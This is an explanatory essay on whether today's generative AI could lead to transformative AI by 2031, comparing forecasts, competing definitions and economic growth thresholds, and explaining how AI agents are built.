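# Transformative AI within five years: whether it is credible, and how it differs from generative AI

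## The five-year claim and what it depends on

Generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, produce text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. Transformative AI, which does not exist yet, would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some AI developers and economists think generative AI could soon lead to transformative AI. The five-year claim is that today's generative systems will have done so by about the end of 2031.

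"Led to" allows for new methods, as long as they develop from the present line of models. "Effects" means that people outside the laboratory would have to be living or working differently by 2031, so a remarkable laboratory demonstration that year would not be enough.

### Who says something like it

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, has brought forward his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) considerably in less than a year. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025), he said in December 2025 that it was five to ten years away, which would be the end of 2030 to the end of 2035. By May 2026 he expected it around 2030 and thought 2029 possible, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). In October 2026 he told *WSJ Magazine* that it was two to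 three years away, which Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) gives as 2028 or 2029.

Over those ten months, the near end of his range moved about two years earlier and the far end about six. The main change is that he no longer allows for the slow cases. In May he explained the change by saying that AI agents had begun to work, which made him more confident that the industry was on the right technical path.

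There are reasons to treat the sequence with caution. Free Press Journal's *It's Soon* (2026) points out that news outlets disagree about Hassabis's earlier figures, and he told Axios in May that he had picked "a little bit provocative" terms to create urgency. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus objects more pointedly in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), comparing the May forecast with an answer Hassabis gave at Davos in January. Hassabis said then that it would take five to ten years to reach a system that could come up with a new theory of physics, found a new genre of art and match the physical skill of athletes. Marcus accepts that definition and thinks nothing will meet it this decade. Hassabis has not obviously relaxed the definition since. In the October profile, he still proposed testing a system by giving it only what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether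 it could derive general relativity.

Even if AGI arrives within five years, an industrial revolution's worth of change may also take longer. In a conversation at Stanford (transcript in McDowell, 2026), Hassabis said AGI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and unfold ten times as fast, over a decade instead of a century. If the change were spread evenly, that would be one industrial revolution a year, and AGI in 2028 or 2029 would make the five-year claim come true around 2030. But the change may be uneven, and if most of it comes late in that decade, 2031 is too early. Hassabis offered the figure to convey scale and did not say when the economy would show the change.

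The "We Must Act Now" statement of July 2026 was more guarded. Its signatories wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this "could" drive a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in a vastly shorter time. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford organised the statement with three other economists, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. More than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it at its release, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that the count was approaching 2,000 two days later.

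The statement's ten-year period, which ends in 2036, applies to the growth in AI's power. The statement gives no date for the economic transformation. Someone who gave the whole scenario a one-in-ten chance could sign in good conscience. Axios attributed the breadth of support to a "tight and vague" text, and the list of names supports this. Daron Acemoglu of MIT signed, though *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes him as the field's most rigorous sceptic of claims about AI and productivity. Acemoglu wanted to steer AI away from replacing workers. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution attacked the statement for calling on policymakers to steer a technology they don't yet understand, but he granted that AI might have big effects. The number of signatures therefore shows that many economists think the outcome is worth preparing for, but it shows very little about when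 they expect it. Korinek came closest to the five-year claim when he said that AI may give societies "only a few years" to adapt. He is on leave from the University of Virginia at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

### Some terms

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to each fragment that might come next. It writes by picking a likely fragment, adding it to the text and repeating. The function has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers train the model by running it on an enormous body of text, comparing its predictions with what actually follows, and adjusting the parameters to reduce the error. Later rounds of training reward answers that people rate highly or that pass automated checks, such as tests for code.

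Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, or fragment of training text. By this rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

An agent is a model that runs in a loop with access to software tools, such as a web browser or a code editor. It chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again, often for many steps with little supervision.

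On the economic side, gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, and GDP growth is its yearly percentage rise after inflation. At 2 per cent a year an economy doubles in 35 years; at 20 per cent it doubles in under four. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and economists find its growth by subtraction:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share of income × labour growth)

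Suppose output grows by 3 per cent, capital by 3 per cent and hours worked by 0.75 per cent, with a third of income going to capital and two thirds to labour. Capital accounts for 1 point of the growth and labour for half a point, which leaves 1.5 points for TFP. Separating TFP from capital's contribution is useful here because building data centres adds to GDP straight away, whether or not the AI inside them ever makes anybody more productive.

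The median forecast is the middle one when all the forecasts are sorted by date. If five people expect AGI in 2029, 2031, 2040, 2060 and 2090, the median is 2040, even though two of them expect it by 2031. So a median well after 2031 doesn't mean that forecasters rule out AGI by then. For a single forecaster, the median is the date by which she thinks the event is 50 per cent likely to have happened.

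A conditional forecast applies only if something else is true. Someone might give AGI a 60 per cent chance of arriving this century and say that, if it arrives, it has a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2045. Her unconditional forecast is then a 30 per cent chance of AGI before 2045. A headline that reported only "2045" would make her sound more confident than she is.

### The five steps

The route from today's chatbots to an industrial revolution by 2031 breaks into five steps:

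1. The present methods can acquire the abilities that today's systems still lack.
2. Measured capability keeps rising at something like its recent pace.
3. The money, chips and electricity behind that rise hold out.
4. AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.
5. Capable AI changes the economy within a few years of its arrival.

Hassabis has doubted whether the present methods are enough. In December 2025 he told Axios that AGI would require scaling up at a minimum, and probably also one or two breakthroughs on the level of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, or AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. In an April 2026 interview that Tom's Guide summarises, he listed remaining weaknesses: models don't keep learning from experience after training, they lose track of information over long tasks, and they still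 make elementary mistakes in reasoning. Whether a breakthrough would count as part of "the present methods" is partly a matter of definition. A new design that engineers could fit into the existing networks, data and chips within a year or two would be compatible with the five-year claim. If the field had to start again from different foundations, meeting the 2031 date would be very hard.

A system could improve every year at everything the tests cover and still never gain abilities it lacks, such as learning on the job. Continued improvement also requires money for larger training runs and more chips to run the finished models, so this part of the claim depends on investors, chip factories and electricity grids as much as on research.

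Only the fourth step, in which AI speeds up its own development, is optional. The claim can hold without it if human researchers with enough chips can reach sufficiently capable AI by about 2029. That feedback loop could still make up for a weakness in another step, for instance by helping researchers find a missing breakthrough sooner or get more out of a limited supply of chips. Hassabis told Axios in May that he had so far seen "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers much more productive but the systems do not yet get better on their own.

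Conditional forecasts are the natural way to put the chain together. Leaving out the optional step, the chance of the whole is

P(methods) × P(rising capability, given methods) × P(resources, given both) × P(fast economic change, given all three)

If each of the four factors has an invented probability of 80 per cent, the product is about 41 per cent, so a person can find every step likely and the conclusion less likely than not. But multiplying four stand-alone guesses will probably give too low a number, because the steps affect each other. Investors, for example, pay for chips partly because they see capability rising. The feedback loop would add to the error, because it would raise several of the factors at once.

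### Which step each camp doubts

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, sorts expert opinion into three positions and splits one of them in two. Language models drafted most of the review and the RAND researchers checked it, so it is more useful as an overview of the debate than as an authority on any particular date.

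| Position | Expected date | Are present methods enough? | Will AI research speed itself up? | Will the economy change fast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s | Yes, with small improvements | Yes, and this shortens the path | Probably |
| Paradigm shift advocates, nearer end | AGI from the mid-2030s to the 2040s | No, they need targeted new designs | Gradually | Uncertain |
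| Paradigm shift advocates, sceptical end | AGI in the 2050s or later | No, they face fundamental limits | Too early to ask | No stated view |
| Economic sceptics | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later | Possibly | Possibly, inside laboratories | No |

Scaling maximalists accept the whole chain. Their main evidence is the scaling laws, the finding that a model's error falls smoothly as compute and data grow, by about the same fraction with each doubling. These laws have held over several orders of magnitude, and the maximalists see no reason in principle for them to stop. Sarma and colleagues give as their example Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who predicted in January 2026 that models would reach the level of Nobel laureates across several fields within one to two years.

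Paradigm shift advocates object to the first step of the argument. They think deep learning (training large neural networks) is a sound foundation, but that more compute won't supply what is missing. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, argues that models built to predict the next fragment of text have no working picture of the physical world and cannot plan. He proposes training systems to predict abstract features of what they observe instead. Some advocates also suspect that current systems can't invent the design that would replace them. If they are right, the feedback loop could not support the five-year claim, because human researchers would have to find the new design first.

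Economic sceptics can accept that AGI will arrive by 2029 and still reject the five-year claim. They point out that robots and factories take years to build and that regulators and courts move slowly, and they expect firms to spend a long time reorganising before they benefit from a new technology. Electricity took two to four decades after its first adoption to raise productivity across American manufacturing. The maximalists answer that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and that very capable systems could help solve the problems that slow their adoption. The sceptics think user counts are a poor measure of how deeply a technology has entered the economy. This dispute is about AI's economic effects rather than its capabilities, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

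People's actual views don't fit these categories well. In December 2025, Hassabis expected to need new breakthroughs, as the nearer paradigm shift advocates do, but the date he now gives matches the maximalists' forecasts.

None of the camps in the review is defined by doubts about money, chips and power. The RAND researchers largely assume that investment and scaling will continue. They mention that tight credit, a shortage of compute, public backlash or regulation could prove them wrong, but they don't analyze that possibility in detail. Both sides of the argument about methods expect test scores to keep rising. They disagree about whether the gains will carry over to unfamiliar problems, and Sarma and colleagues think the best evidence will come from models whose training runs cost 10 billion dollars or more. To assess the feedback loop, Sarma and colleagues would track the share of AI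 research that AI carries out, though companies keep most of that data private. They are least hopeful about settling the economic question early, because quick uptake that barely shows in national statistics would fit both a slow technology and the first years of a transformative one.

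## What transformative AI means and how it differs from generative AI

Whether generative AI can lead to transformative AI by 2031 depends partly on what "transformative" means. Some definitions only require engineers to build a certain kind of system, while others require the economy to have changed already, which could take many more years. People using different definitions could therefore watch the same events and disagree by a decade about when transformative AI arrived.

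### The original definitions

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) roughly defines transformative AI as AI which "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". At the time, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was preparing to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. The definition came from a question its staff liked to ask about any cause, which was how large the effects could possibly be. Karnofsky asked whether AI could compare with the most significant developments in history, which he considered to be those two revolutions.

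He thought this left a lot of room for judgement, so he added a detailed definition with three tests. AI counts as transformative if it passes any one of them.

- The scientist test: AI could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology, and people eventually credit that technology with being the main driver of a transition on the scale of the two revolutions.
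- The wage test: AI could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or the tasks that earned over half of the world's wages, without human help and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- The AI-centred technology test: surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built around AI becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

Under the scientist test, AI must be able to work alone, but it doesn't have to do so in practice. Karnofsky thought people and AI together might well make faster progress than AI by itself. He included the condition to distinguish such systems clearly from the AI of 2016.

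The wage test's "without human help" condition excludes a legal assistant whose drafts a lawyer has to check. Its cost condition excludes a system that does an accountant's job for ten times an accountant's salary. Counting wages instead of jobs makes the test easier for software to pass, because a minority of jobs pays much of the world's wages. In a world with six farmhands who earn 1 unit each and four office workers who earn 5 each, software that could replace only the office workers would cover 40 per cent of the jobs but about 77 per cent of the wages (20 of 26 units), so it would pass. An AI without a body could plausibly pass the real test even if it could not do most of the world's manual work.

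Fixing the list of tasks at 2016 also keeps the threshold from shifting as people take up new work. The investor Vinod Khosla has proposed a threshold of 80 per cent of the tasks in 80 per cent of jobs. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, object that automation shapes which tasks people do. Machines have probably taken over more than 80 per cent of what people did in 1800, and people now do other things. If the list keeps changing this way, AI could take over one kind of work after another and never reach 80 per cent.

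Karnofsky acknowledged that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other. He thought AI that met the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one too, but it might not if, for instance, governments stopped employers from using it.

### Building it, using it and feeling the effects

The rough definition is effect-based, so AI satisfies it only by changing society. AI could pass the wage test, which is capability-based, in a laboratory before any employer had bought the system. AI could therefore satisfy the two definitions years apart. Suppose that in 2030 a developer shows that its system can do most of the work people did in 2016, for the price of a human worker. Firms spend several years reorganising around it, and economic growth rises sharply in 2037. Transformative AI would then have arrived in 2030 by the wage test, but in 2037 at the earliest by the rough definition.

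AI might also transform society before it can do anything close to half of the world's paid work, for example by helping human scientists find a very cheap source of energy.

The scientist test depends partly on capability, namely whether AI can do the whole job of a research team. But it also requires people to have credited the resulting technology with a historic transition, which they couldn't do until the transition had happened. The wage test is therefore the only one of the three that somebody could apply in real time.

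Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, distinguishes between when developers create transformative AI, when people deploy it and when it changes society. The group stresses that the length of the gaps is very uncertain. After a developer trains, tests and releases a model, other companies build it into their products, and their customers gradually change how they work. Convergence Analysis argues that this could go quickly because people have taken up each new technology faster than the last, and because sufficiently powerful agents might not have to wait for people to adopt them. The argument about agents is more speculative, since it depends on the agents' goals and on how much money and equipment they can get.

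There are also reasons to expect a long wait. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe a model in which firms at first leave much of the new intelligence unused. Genius-level AI is most valuable for problems with no routine solution, but managers have designed most workflows so that nobody has to solve them. The value comes later, when managers redesign the work. Measurement adds a further delay. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites research by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson on the "productivity J-curve", in which the measured gains from a new technology appear only after the costs, because firms may have to invest heavily in reorganisation and other intangibles that official statistics initially miss.

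Open Philanthropy's staff found that most people who encountered its rough definition of transformative AI misunderstood it. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, partly blamed talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to a much smaller change. To show the scale he had in mind, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the first industrial revolution was much larger than those after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions.

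In a footnote, Muehlhauser also made the definition considerably easier to satisfy. He meant that developments in AI might have more or less "locked in" an impact of this size within the next few decades, even if the world had not yet felt it. He wrote that the industrial revolution's eventual effects may similarly have been all but guaranteed by 1810, though most of them came later.

This adds another possible date, the hardest one to check. Nobody in 1810 could have confirmed from the statistics of the day that a transformation was guaranteed, and anyone who says in 2031 that AI has locked one in will be making a forecast that others can dispute. Open Philanthropy's own estimate from this period, at least a 10 per cent chance by 2036, was about when somebody would develop transformative AI, so it is not an estimate of how likely the economy is to look different by then. The five-year claim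 is stronger than a claim about either development or lock-in, because it requires effects outside the laboratory by 2031. It does not require the whole transition to be over, which would be unreasonable given that the industrial revolution took about a century.

### Three sizes of transformation

By 2019 other writers were using "transformative AI" more loosely. The political scientist Allan Dafoe had defined it as advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", which leaves open what counts as radical. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) tried to sort out the different meanings by looking at how earlier technologies had changed society.

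Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone decided that all transformative changes are practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo them, whatever its motivation, knowledge and resources. Electricity is an example, since removing it now would probably kill a great many people by disrupting healthcare and trade. They proposed three levels of transformative change because irreversible changes differ in how much of life they affect and how extreme they are.

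- Narrowly transformative AI could irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- Transformative AI, with no adverb, could irreversibly change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A rise in productivity across the economy would be a key sign of it.
- Radically transformative AI could also alter the measures of human progress and well-being as drastically as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

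Unfortunately, this gives the plain term a new meaning. Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's "radically transformative AI", and AI that reached only their middle level would fall short of his definition. Two papers could both predict "transformative AI" within ten years, with one using the term for change on the scale of the electric motor and the other for change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

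At all three levels, AI qualifies if it could lead to the change in question, because, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out, nobody can be certain in advance that it will. The research organisation Epoch AI gets a similar result by defining transformative AI as AI that "if deployed widely, would precipitate a change comparable to the industrial revolution" (quoted by Convergence Analysis). Under either definition, AI could count as transformative even if every government had banned it or nobody outside the laboratory had noticed it. Defining it by its potential is reasonable for people who want to prepare for a technology before it spreads.

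### Growth thresholds

Economists have looked for a numerical sign that a transformation is under way. In their 2024 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention real output growth of at least 30 per cent a year, roughly ten times the average since industrialisation. They take this figure from Tom Davidson's report on explosive growth for Open Philanthropy.

Doubling times make it easier to see how extreme this is. An economy that grows at a constant yearly rate doubles in

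ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + growth rate)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm and the rate is a decimal, so that 2.5 per cent is 0.025.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 5 years (start = 1) | Size after 28 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 per cent | about 28 years | 1.13 | 2.0 |
| 3.5 per cent | about 20 years | 1.19 | 2.6 |
| 30 per cent | about 2.6 years | 3.7 | about 1,550 |

An extra percentage point of growth a year makes a large difference over a generation, but after five years it leaves the economy only about 5 per cent bigger than it would otherwise have been, which an ordinary boom could also do. If AI turns out to be about as important as other major technologies, the GDP figures for 2031 may not show it clearly, even if its benefits begin at once. Growth of 30 per cent a year would be obvious without statistical analysis.

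The industrial revolution raised economic growth to 2 or 3 per cent a year, after thousands of years in which economies had barely grown. The 30 per cent threshold matches the size of that jump in the growth rate, rather than the rate that followed. Someone could reasonably think that a smaller jump, sustained for several decades, would also deserve comparison with the industrial revolution.

A lower threshold is based on total factor productivity (TFP). According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) defines transformative AI as AI that raises TFP growth to at least three to five times its historical rate. In the earlier example of an economy that grows by 3 per cent a year, TFP accounts for half of the growth, or 1.5 points. Multiplying that by three to five gives 4.5 to 7.5 points. If the other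 contributions stayed the same, the economy would grow by 6 to 9 per cent a year and double in about 12 to 8 years. Growth this fast would attract more investment, so the total would probably be higher, though it could still be far below 30 per cent. A boom in data-centre construction could lift GDP growth for a while, but it would not by itself meet the TFP threshold.

Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* shows how far ordinary forecasts are from these thresholds. Several mainstream estimates put AI's contribution at around 1.5 points of labour productivity growth a year. Adding that to growth of 2.5 per cent gives 4 per cent, at which the economy doubles in just under 18 years. In the scenario Anthropic calls extreme, GDP is 32 per cent higher by 2030, which is about 7 per cent a year over four years, or almost 10 if it comes on top of growth of 2.5 per cent. Even that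 would fall far short of the 30 per cent threshold, though it might pass the TFP one.

All of these thresholds share the weaknesses of GDP. Diane Coyle and John Poquiz, whose work Agrawal and colleagues summarise, argue that current statistics miss free digital goods and improvements in personalised services. If AI gave everybody excellent free medical advice, people's lives could improve a great deal while GDP hardly changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues doubt that any single indicator has a sharp boundary beyond which AI becomes transformative. They would track many at once, including wages, interest rates, energy use and the share of income that goes to workers. Using many indicators is sensible for research, but makes it harder to say on a given date whether a prediction has come true.

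### How it compares with AGI and superintelligence

Definitions of AGI usually describe what a system can do. *AGI*, a briefing by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives several. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR itself uses the term for AI that can do almost all non-physical work as well as an expert, including difficult projects that take months. Researchers at Google DeepMind have divided AGI into levels. At the level they call "competent", AI does better than at least half of skilled adults, and they thought this might bring rapid social change.

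OpenAI's wording is very close to the wage test, so under it AGI and transformative AI are nearly the same thing. Other definitions identify AGI by its effects. METR cites reports that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on a figure of 100 billion dollars in profits, and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had spoken of the world economy growing 10 per cent a year. At that rate, world output would double in a little over seven years, a historic change, whereas a company might make 100 billion dollars in profits just by selling something very popular. So readers can't tell from the label "AGI" alone whether a forecast is about a machine or about the economy.

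Some economists, by contrast, define transformative AI purely by capability. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines it as a set of algorithms that could let unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people. These algorithms would allow full automation of human labour "if implemented", but the definition doesn't require anyone to implement them. This standard is more demanding than OpenAI's definition of AGI, since "every" task includes plumbing and surgery. Recent surveys of AI researchers define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in much the same way, as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The older definition of HLMI that Karnofsky cited in 2016 only required AI to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

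Dario Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses in a data center" also describes capability. Agrawal and colleagues take it to mean millions of systems that perform at or above the level of the world's brightest people in virtually all cognitive fields, each working 10 to 100 times faster than any human. They used it as one description of transformative AI at a conference of economists in September 2025, where they asked participants to assume that such a technology existed and work out its economic effects. The description doesn't settle those effects, because systems that satisfy most capability-based definitions of AGI could still spend years waiting for laboratory results or regulatory approval.

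A superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, greatly outperforms people in virtually all domains of interest. Amodei's geniuses might individually fall short of this, since each would only need to match the best human minds, but millions of them working together at high speed might well qualify. None of the usual definitions of transformative AI requires superintelligence, though a superintelligence would probably pass the wage test.

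Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be the more inclusive term, because a few very strong abilities could be enough. An AI might read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, and still be very bad at running a restaurant. Convergence Analysis gives darker examples, such as a totalitarian state that uses AI to defeat its rivals and then becomes extremely stable. AGI could also exist without being transformative, at least for a while. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that some prominent writers already think AGI is here, while its transformative economic effects are still to come.

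### What makes AI generative

Generative AI consists of models trained on text, images, sound, video or code to produce new items of the same general kind, such as a paragraph that nobody had written before. Other AI systems produce different kinds of output. A spam filter assigns an email to one of two categories, a bank's credit model calculates the probability that a customer will repay a loan, and DeepMind's AlphaGo chose moves in a game of Go.

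Generative AI is now central enough to the field to appear in the title of the latest report from AI100, a Stanford study in which a panel of experts assesses AI every five years. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the panel, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, published the report on 10 November 2026 as *AI Goes Mainstream: The Scaling Era and the Rise of Generative AI*. Smith's *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (2026) reports that the panel credits the main advances in generative AI since 2021 to scaling, which means building systems with ever more computing power and data. Scaling explains how the systems improved, but it doesn't change what "generative" means. A model that books a flight by writing commands for a web browser is still generating text, even if the user only cares about the booking.

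"Generative" therefore describes a system's output, while "transformative" describes its effect on society. A system can be one, both or neither. An image generator for birthday cards is generative but will change society very little. A future language model that did most of the world's office work would be generative and probably transformative.

Transformative AI also need not be generative. Karnofsky wrote his tests in 2016, before the Transformer existed, and mentioned neither text nor images in them. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that surveillance and swarms of armed drones could irreversibly change policing and war even without further technical advances. For wider effects, they suggested offline reinforcement learning, which teaches a system to make decisions from records of past ones and could automate decision-making in business and healthcare. They also named larger language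 models as another plausible route. The five-year claim depends on the language-model route, with whatever new methods developers add to it.

If the five-year claim comes true, the systems responsible will very likely still produce text and code, and people will call them transformative because of how the economy changed. It is therefore misleading to say that generative AI is "giving way to" transformative AI. Generative AI may also be only one of several causes. As Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out, historians don't agree that the steam engine or any other single technology brought about the industrial revolution, and clusters of inventions seem to have done it together. A cluster that included language models, robots and better scientific instruments would fit that history more closely than a chatbot alone.

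### Is generative AI already transformative?

Many people would say that the transformation has already happened. Smith reports that the AI100 panel compares AI to the World Wide Web as a disruptive technology and concludes that it is already transforming software development, mathematics and the creative industries. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review groups AI with electricity and the internet, but only for its "potential to transform" societies. If the changes the panel describes are enough to count as transformative, AI seems to meet the definition already, before 2031.

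The case is strongest for narrow transformation. The AI100 panel found that generated images, audio and video have ended the century-old assumption that photographs and recordings can be trusted as evidence. It is hard to see how anyone could restore that assumption now that the software is everywhere, so this looks like a practically irreversible change in one important domain. Criminals already use cloned voices for fraud and extortion. Infobae reports that Americans lost almost 21 billion dollars to scams and other internet crime in 2025, 26 per cent more than the year before, and that the panel attributes much of the increase to AI.

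It is less clear that generative AI has reached the level of electricity. Economists call such inventions general-purpose technologies. In the definition that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone adopt, these start out with much scope for improvement and eventually have many uses, wide adoption and many spillover effects. Generative AI has many uses and has spread fast. Exame's *IA generativa chega a 53% da população mundial em três anos* (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that it reached about 53 per cent of the world's population in three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. But the same article puts use in the United States at 28.3 per cent and ranks the country 24th, which is hard to reconcile with the global figure unless the two measure use in different ways. Among the organisations in the AI Index, 88 per cent use AI in some form, but in most business functions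 the share that uses agents is still below 10 per cent.

The economic benefits are harder to find. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the panel's judgement that AI "is not yet paying its way". As Infobae describes it, the AI100 report's labour market evidence is mixed. By June 2026, employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed work. An Anthropic study found slower hiring of young people in exposed occupations but no extra unemployment, and research in Denmark found no effect on earnings or hours worked.

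A few disappointing years don't show that generative AI will fail as a general-purpose technology. Defenders of the electricity comparison can point out that the J-curve predicts such years, because firms pay for reorganisation before they benefit from it. But a technology that never repaid its costs would look much the same in its early years, so fitting the J-curve isn't evidence of success either.

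If generative AI does prove comparable to electricity or the Web, it would be at the middle of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's three levels and among the most important inventions of the century, but it still wouldn't meet Karnofsky's definition. People usually use "third industrial revolution" to mean computers and the Web, and Muehlhauser wrote his clarification partly because changes of that size are so much smaller than the one he had in mind. The objection is correct about the everyday meaning of "transformative", but the five-year claim uses the rough definition. Passing a capability-based test by 2031 would make that claim more plausible but wouldn't be enough to make it true.

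| Definition | What it measures | What would show that AI had met it |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, rough definition | Effect on society | A transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution |
| Karnofsky, scientist test | Capability, then effect | AI able to do all the work of human scientists on a technology that people later credit with such a transition |
| Karnofsky, wage test | Capability | Trials in which AI does the tasks behind most 2016 jobs, or over half of 2016 wages, unaided and at similar cost |
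| Karnofsky, AI-centred technology test | Effect on society | Surveillance, weapons or similar technology as the main driver of such a transition |
| Muehlhauser's reading of the rough definition | Whether the effect is more or less locked in | A judgement that later history could confirm |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, narrowly transformative | Potential effect on one domain | Good reason to expect irreversible change in, say, warfare or education |
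| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, transformative | Potential effect on most of life | Good reason to expect change like that from electricity, including a broad rise in productivity |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, radically transformative | Potential effect on human progress and well-being | Good reason to expect change like that from the industrial revolution |
| Growth threshold in Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Effect on output | Real output growing by at least 30 per cent a year |
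| TFP threshold, as Wladawsky-Berger reports it | Effect on productivity | TFP growth at least three to five times its historical rate |
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | Capability | Unaided machines better than people at every economically valuable task |
| Amodei's "country of geniuses", as Agrawal and colleagues explain it | Capability | Millions of fast systems at or above the level of the brightest people in virtually all cognitive fields |
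| AGI in OpenAI's charter | Capability | Autonomous systems better than people at most economically valuable work |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Capability | A system far better than people in virtually all domains |
| Generative AI | Type of output | New text, images, sound, video or code from a trained model |

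## What today's systems can do beyond generating content, and what they lack

AI agents still work by generating text. Developers have made them useful for long jobs by training the underlying models further and connecting them to ordinary software. The five-year claim assumes that methods like these can also supply the abilities today's systems lack.

### From text generator to agent

A language model trained only to predict the next token is good at continuing text and not much else. If a user types a question, the model may respond with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. This training teaches the model a great deal about facts, grammar and programming languages, but it rewards likely text, whether or not the text is correct. Developers turned such models into the chatbots of 2023 by training them on examples of helpful answers and on people's ratings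 of the models' answers.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards correct answers. The developer gives the model a problem that a program can mark, such as a sum with a known answer or a function that must pass certain tests. The model writes several attempts, the program scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. One common method weights each attempt in proportion to its score minus the group's average. If two attempts out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so training pushes the model towards each success with a weight of 0.75 and away from each failure with a weight of 0.25. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the method needs problems that the model can already solve occasionally. It also needs a check that is hard to fool.

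Developers also let models compute for longer before they answer. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it produces, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 4 × 10¹³ operations for a 200-token reply. If it first writes 20,000 tokens of working, it needs about a hundred times as many. Later tokens can build on the working, and reinforcement learning encourages useful habits, such as checking a result or trying another approach. These "reasoning models" solve many problems that earlier models got wrong, partly because they can catch their own mistakes.

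The last ingredient is the software that turns a model into an agent by carrying out the commands the model writes and adding the results to its input. That input has a length limit, called the context window, so agents on long jobs save notes in files and read them back later.

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice for one order. In 2023 a programmer would have guessed which function was at fault and pasted it into a chatbot. The chatbot would have suggested a plausible fix without seeing the rest of the shop's code or running anything. She would have tried the fix, pasted the error message back in, and repeated this until the code worked or she gave up.

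A 2026 agent can start from the customer's complaint. It searches the code for the payment function, writes a test that submits the same order twice, and runs the test to confirm the fault. It then edits the function, finds that the change broke refunds, and tries again. The programmer receives a finished set of changes to review.

The agent now does the trying and correcting that the programmer used to do by hand. But the model still produces one token at a time, and its parameters don't change during the job. The programmer still decides whether the fault is worth fixing and whether the repair is safe to release.

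### The Bun port

A real job from May 2026 shows how far this can go. People download Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release computer memory by hand. Forgetting to release it makes a program use more and more memory, and releasing it too early can crash the program. Sumner wanted to switch to Rust, a language whose compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) rejects many of these mistakes. But he thought translating Bun's 535,496 lines by hand would take three engineers about a year, during which they could not fix or improve anything else.

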